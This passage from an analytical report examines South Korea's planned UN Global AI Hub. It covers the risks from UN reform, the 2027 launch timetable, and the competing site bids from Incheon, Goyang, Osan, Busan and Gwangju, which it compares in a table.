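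The agencies may want the money more than the hub. A health or refugee agency that has lost a large donor may describe existing work as an AI project to keep it going. The work could still be useful, but it would not produce a shared platform. South Korea could guard against this by funding only joint projects to which at least two agencies contribute data or staff.

Reform could also close or merge some of the hub's partners. In 2025 Guterres proposed closing UNAIDS by the end of 2026 and studying a merger between UNDP and UNOPS, the UN body that manages projects for others. Member states that want fewer programmes may be reluctant to approve a new organisation in South Korea, even a well-funded one. They are more likely to accept a programme inside an existing agency, especially if it replaces some of the agencies' separate systems.

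### Whether the hub can open in 2027

The task force aims to launch the hub in 2027, and that year's budget becomes available on January 1. As of early December 2026, no signed headquarters agreement, published draft or bill for the hub is publicly known. The working groups planned in May could be negotiating a text in private.

South Korea may need a law as well as an agreement. In 2013, it passed a special law to support the Green Climate Fund's operations. A similar law for the hub could authorise long-term funding and the free use of public buildings, and would be harder for a later government to undo than a prime-ministerial directive.

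Judging by the Fund's timetable, a permanent headquarters is unlikely to open in 2027. If the government chose a site in March 2027 and moved as fast as it did for the Fund, it would sign the agreement in November 2027 and open the headquarters in spring 2028. The hub would probably take longer, because the Fund was already a single organisation with a board that could approve the agreement.

A programme under one agency could start sooner. The agency's head could probably sign a funding agreement with the science ministry without waiting for a new treaty, and the first staff could work from an existing UN office in South Korea under the immunities that office already has. They could begin with public statistics and wait to use personal records until the agencies had a binding agreement on data.

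## How the site in South Korea is being chosen

By early December 2026, the hub had no site. Four cities had announced that they wanted to host it: Incheon, Goyang and Osan in the region around Seoul, and Busan on the south-east coast. The city research institute in Gwangju, in the south-west, had argued for a bid. Incheon expected the science ministry to invite proposals within weeks, but there was no sign that the ministry had done so or confirmed any dates.

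### The budget and the call for bids

The April supplementary budget included 500 million won (a few hundred thousand dollars) to be used only for choosing a site. That could pay for a study of the hub's requirements, a panel of evaluators and visits to the candidate cities.

박 named the National Information Society Agency and the science ministry as joint leaders of the work. The agency has its headquarters in Daegu because an earlier policy moved public bodies out of the Seoul area.

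The ministry will choose the site through an open call, according to Herald Business' *인천, 글로벌 AI 허브 유치전 본격화* (2026). South Korean ministries usually publish the criteria for such calls and the points for each, and local governments submit proposals. A panel of outside experts then reads the proposals, hears presentations and sometimes visits the sites. The prime minister's hosting committee may also have to approve the result, since choosing between large cities is as much a political decision as a technical one. President Lee's choice will disappoint at least one mayor from his own party, because Park Chan-dae of Incheon and Jeon Jae-soo of Busan both belong to it.

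The expected dates have become later and more specific. In August, Asia Business Daily's *Goyang City to Pursue Hosting of UN Global AI Hub* (2026) reported that the government would invite bids in the second half of the year and choose a site by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. On November 25, 김 reported Incheon's own forecast that the call for bids would come in December, with proposals due in January and a decision around February 2027. Five days later, Herald Business wrote that the call was still to come.

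Under Incheon's timetable, cities would have about a month, over the New Year holidays, to write their proposals. That is enough for Incheon, Goyang and Busan, which have been preparing for months, but a city that waited for the official criteria would struggle. The evaluators would also have only a few weeks, which is enough to check train times and inspect an office, but a promise of local funding is harder to assess if the city council has not yet voted on it.

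### What the site must hold

The planned campus would bring in universities, research institutes and companies as well as resident staff from international organisations, according to Herald Business. The government has not published a floor area, a number of residents or any selection criteria.

The hub may need much less space than the group of buildings that the word "campus" suggests. At 15 square metres a person, a common allowance for offices, 100 staff would need 1,500 square metres, or one or two floors of a tower. A thousand staff would need a large building of their own. The number of staff is still unsettled, so the cities have been preparing bids without knowing how much space the hub will need.

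The hub's planned work would require offices where the agencies control who enters, rooms for international meetings and a secure connection to the agencies' own data. Foreign staff would want housing, health care in English and international schools. Engineers can use computers in another city over a network, so the hub would not need a data center next door, and a local stock of AI chips is a weaker argument for a site than some candidates suggest.

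### Incheon

Incheon is offering Songdo, a district built largely on reclaimed land, where the Green Climate Fund and 14 other international organisations have offices. In July, Park Chan-dae asked their representatives to support the bid and said few cities in the world had 15 such bodies within walking distance of one another. Asia Business Daily's *Incheon City Holds Meeting of International Organization Representatives* (2026) reports that the first organisation, a UN training centre for information technology, came to Songdo in 2006.

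Songdo's cluster of organisations is an advantage because the city has two decades of experience with foreign staff and their families, and a small hub could share meeting rooms and services with its neighbours. But most of the organisations in Songdo are not the ones that would move into the hub. The World Bank is a partner in the hub and has its digital center in Songdo, but UNDP, UNHCR and the IOM have their Korean offices in Seoul.

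Incheon also has the country's main international airport and a large port, and its plan for testing AI includes both. 김 reports that a working group with the airport and port operators will look for transport and logistics problems on which to try new tools. Another group, which includes a technology standards association and the local chamber of commerce, is to help companies sell the results. Both groups belong to a larger council that the city plans to launch on December 16.

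This part of the bid seems aimed more at local companies than at the agencies. The WFP could learn something from a busy port, but a test at one of the world's best-equipped airports would show little about whether a tool works in a rural clinic. The mayor also has a wider industrial programme to promote. 이데일리's *박찬대 인천시장, AI 거점 육성 시동…11개 공약 중점 추진* (2026) reports that he had begun work on 11 AI pledges by September.

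Incheon has put a vice mayor in charge of the bid. On November 30, about 100 people, including members of the city council and the National Assembly, attended a ceremony to declare their support. The city has not publicly named a building for the hub or a sum of money.

### Goyang and Osan

Goyang, a city of about a million people north-west of Seoul, bases its bid on KINTEX, the country's largest exhibition centre. The city says the hub could start using offices and conference rooms there immediately. It also says that Incheon airport is about 40 minutes away and that the train to Seoul Station takes 18 minutes. Songdo is close to the airport but much further from central Seoul by rail, so Goyang may be more convenient for staff who often meet diplomats or ministry officials in Seoul.

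KINTEX, an exhibition centre, would suit conferences better than daily work on confidential data, because it receives crowds of visitors and the agencies would need an area that only they control. The city expects to finish other sites by 2027, including a business district called Ilsan Technovalley and a third KINTEX hall.

Goyang proposed the theme "AI for Peace" because it is near the heavily guarded border with North Korea. The city also wants to teach AI law with a judicial training institute. The theme is distinctive, but it does not make North Korea more willing to share data, and a location so close to the border could worry foreign staff.

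In July, Goyang set up a task force to study locations, living conditions, local ordinances and financial support, according to Asia Business Daily's *Min Kyungsun's AI Initiative*. The article also reports that the city cites its place on a 2024 BBC list of five sustainable cities, but that is a weak reason to put an AI office there. Mayor Min Kyung-sun hopes that one international organisation would attract others and help turn a commuter town into a self-sufficient city. Songdo's history gives this some support, although its cluster took 20 years to grow.

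Osan, a smaller city south of Seoul, announced its interest in April, seven weeks before the local elections. Lee Gwon-jae, the mayor at the time, wanted to put the hub in Segyo 3, a planned new town, and create a "Korean-style Silicon Valley" near the region's chip factories. Segyo 3 has not been built yet, so any hub staff starting in 2027 would need temporary offices elsewhere.

The bid also rests on a misunderstanding of what the agencies do. Asia Business Daily's *Osan City Pursues ‘Global AI Hub’ in Segyo 3 New City* links the ITU to reducing defects in chip production and the WHO to developing the medical hardware industry. These tasks are not part of the agencies' main work, and neither agency has an obvious reason to be near a chip factory.

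### Busan and Gwangju

Busan has the most specific building plan. On October 28, Jeon Jae-soo said the city would secure move-in-ready offices for the hub in the Centum City business district in 2027. By 2030 it would provide a permanent base in the district's Unicorn Tower, according to Busan Ilbo's *'글로벌 AI 허브 유치하겠다' 부산시 AI 대전환 전략 발표* (2026). This two-step plan would suit a hub that starts small and grows only if the agencies send more people.

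The city signed cooperation agreements with eight partners that day, including BNK Financial Group, Intel Korea, Pusan National University, the office that runs the UN war cemetery in Busan, and Royal Russell School, a British independent school. The school matters because families often decide whether an international employee accepts a posting. The cemetery office gives Busan a historical link with the UN but no experience of running aid or technology programmes.

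Busan's AI facilities are more modest than its plans. In July, Busan Metropolitan City (2026) announced a data center for the shipbuilding and maritime industries, which will have 32 advanced GPUs and 168 Korean-made AI chips and cost 18.3 billion won through June 2027. In June, Busan Metropolitan City (2026) announced a 16.8 billion won project to test smart-city technology in Centum City, with 8 billion won from the national government. Neither sum is for the hub, and the city has not announced how much it would spend on it.

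In August, Busan showed that it can win a hosting contest when the government chose it over Jeju for the UN Ocean Conference of June 2028, which should bring about 15,000 visitors. 주 (2026), in *부산, 2028 UN해양총회 개최 도시 선정*, attributes the choice to the port, the city's conference facilities and its concentration of maritime institutions. But a conference lasts about a week, so it requires hotels and halls more than schools and long-term housing. If the government again favours a city that already has related institutions, that would help Songdo this time.

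The case for Gwangju comes from the Gwangju Institute and is not a formal bid by the city. The institute cites the computing power of the city's national AI data center and the city's history of democracy and human rights, symbolised by the May 1980 uprising against military rule. It argues that Gwangju could contribute to debates on democratic control of AI and help correct AI systems' bias towards English and Western culture. The agencies could also use the surrounding countryside and coast to test tools for farming, fishing and ageing villages, which is more relevant to much of their work than being near an airport.

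According to Asia Business Daily, the institute calls for a return to normal operations at Muan airport, better international telecommunications, and more housing, health care and international schools for foreigners. It also recommends offering land and help with running costs. Improving the city's infrastructure and services would take years, so the city would be a difficult choice for an opening in 2027.

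The table compares the five places on the main points. Most entries are claims by the cities or their supporters, and the ministry has not yet assessed them.

| City | International organisations | Transport | Land and buildings | AI facilities | Local money for the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incheon (Songdo) | 15 | Main international airport, port | No building named | Smart-city, airport and port test sites | No sum announced |
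| Goyang | None cited in the bid | Airport in 40 minutes, Seoul Station in 18 | KINTEX space available now | Technology district due by 2027 | Under study |
| Osan | None cited in the bid | Location south of Seoul | Planned new town | Nearby chip industry | No sum announced |
| Busan | UN cemetery office | Port, far from Seoul | Offices in 2027, permanent base by 2030 | Small industrial data center, smart-city projects | No sum announced |
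| Gwangju (no formal bid) | None cited by the institute | Muan airport not operating normally | Land support recommended | More than 2,500 GPUs | Operating support recommended |

### The Seoul region or the rest of the country

Just over half of South Koreans live in Seoul, Incheon and the surrounding province. The Lee government wants to spread growth through a policy called "five poles, three specials", which divides the country into five large regions and three self-governing provinces. 최 (2026), in *[국가AI전략위원회 지역특위] 5극·3특 시대, 지역 AX와 K-AI 도시를 잇다* reported that speakers at a conference in late November called for organising the ministries' scattered AI projects around the regions. Prime Minister Han, who formally chairs the hosting committee, spoke in September in favour of relocating public institutions. If the ministry weights regional balance heavily, Busan would gain the most among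 the declared bidders.

The policy does not require every new institution to go to the regions, though, and the government has another AI project to offer them. In September it confirmed seven districts for the Asia-Pacific AI hub (이, 2026, *정부, 아태 AI 특화지구 7곳 확정…지역 거점 '글로벌 실증허브'로*). The districts build on existing regional AI centres and are meant to help foreign companies enter Korea and Korean companies expand abroad. ETNews describes this project as separate from the bid for the UN agencies' AI work. The government could therefore place the Global AI Hub near Seoul and say that the regions already have a share of its international AI plans.

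A site near Seoul would probably make recruitment easier. The embassies are in Seoul, most long-haul flights use Incheon, and UN employees' spouses have a better chance of finding work there than in Busan or Gwangju. Asia Business Daily reported that the agencies' American and European staff already prefer Western postings, so the agencies will not want to make the move harder.

The economic benefit to a region also depends on the hub's size. Busan's digital industry has about 41,000 workers, so 100 international jobs would add very little. The city might gain more from visiting delegations, companies that want to work with the agencies, and the prestige of the UN name, but nobody has published an estimate of these effects.

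Breeze in Busan thought it possible to spread the hub over several sites, which would be a popular compromise. It would be better to keep the staff together and send only the trials and computing elsewhere, because dividing the agencies' staff among cities would make a shared platform harder to build. A team in Songdo could use Gwangju's computers and test a farming tool in a nearby village, and the nine agencies would not have to open offices in both places.

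The agencies have said very little in public about where they want to be, and none of the nine is known to have named a preferred city. Any of the cities could accommodate what UNICEF has asked for. Representatives who met at Incheon's invitation in July promised closer cooperation with the city, but they spoke for organisations already in Songdo, not for the hub's future tenants.

This silence is a risk for the ministry. It can choose a city by itself, but each agency then decides whether to send people there. The ministry could reduce the risk by asking the agencies for their minimum requirements before it publishes the call, or by giving them seats on the evaluation panel.
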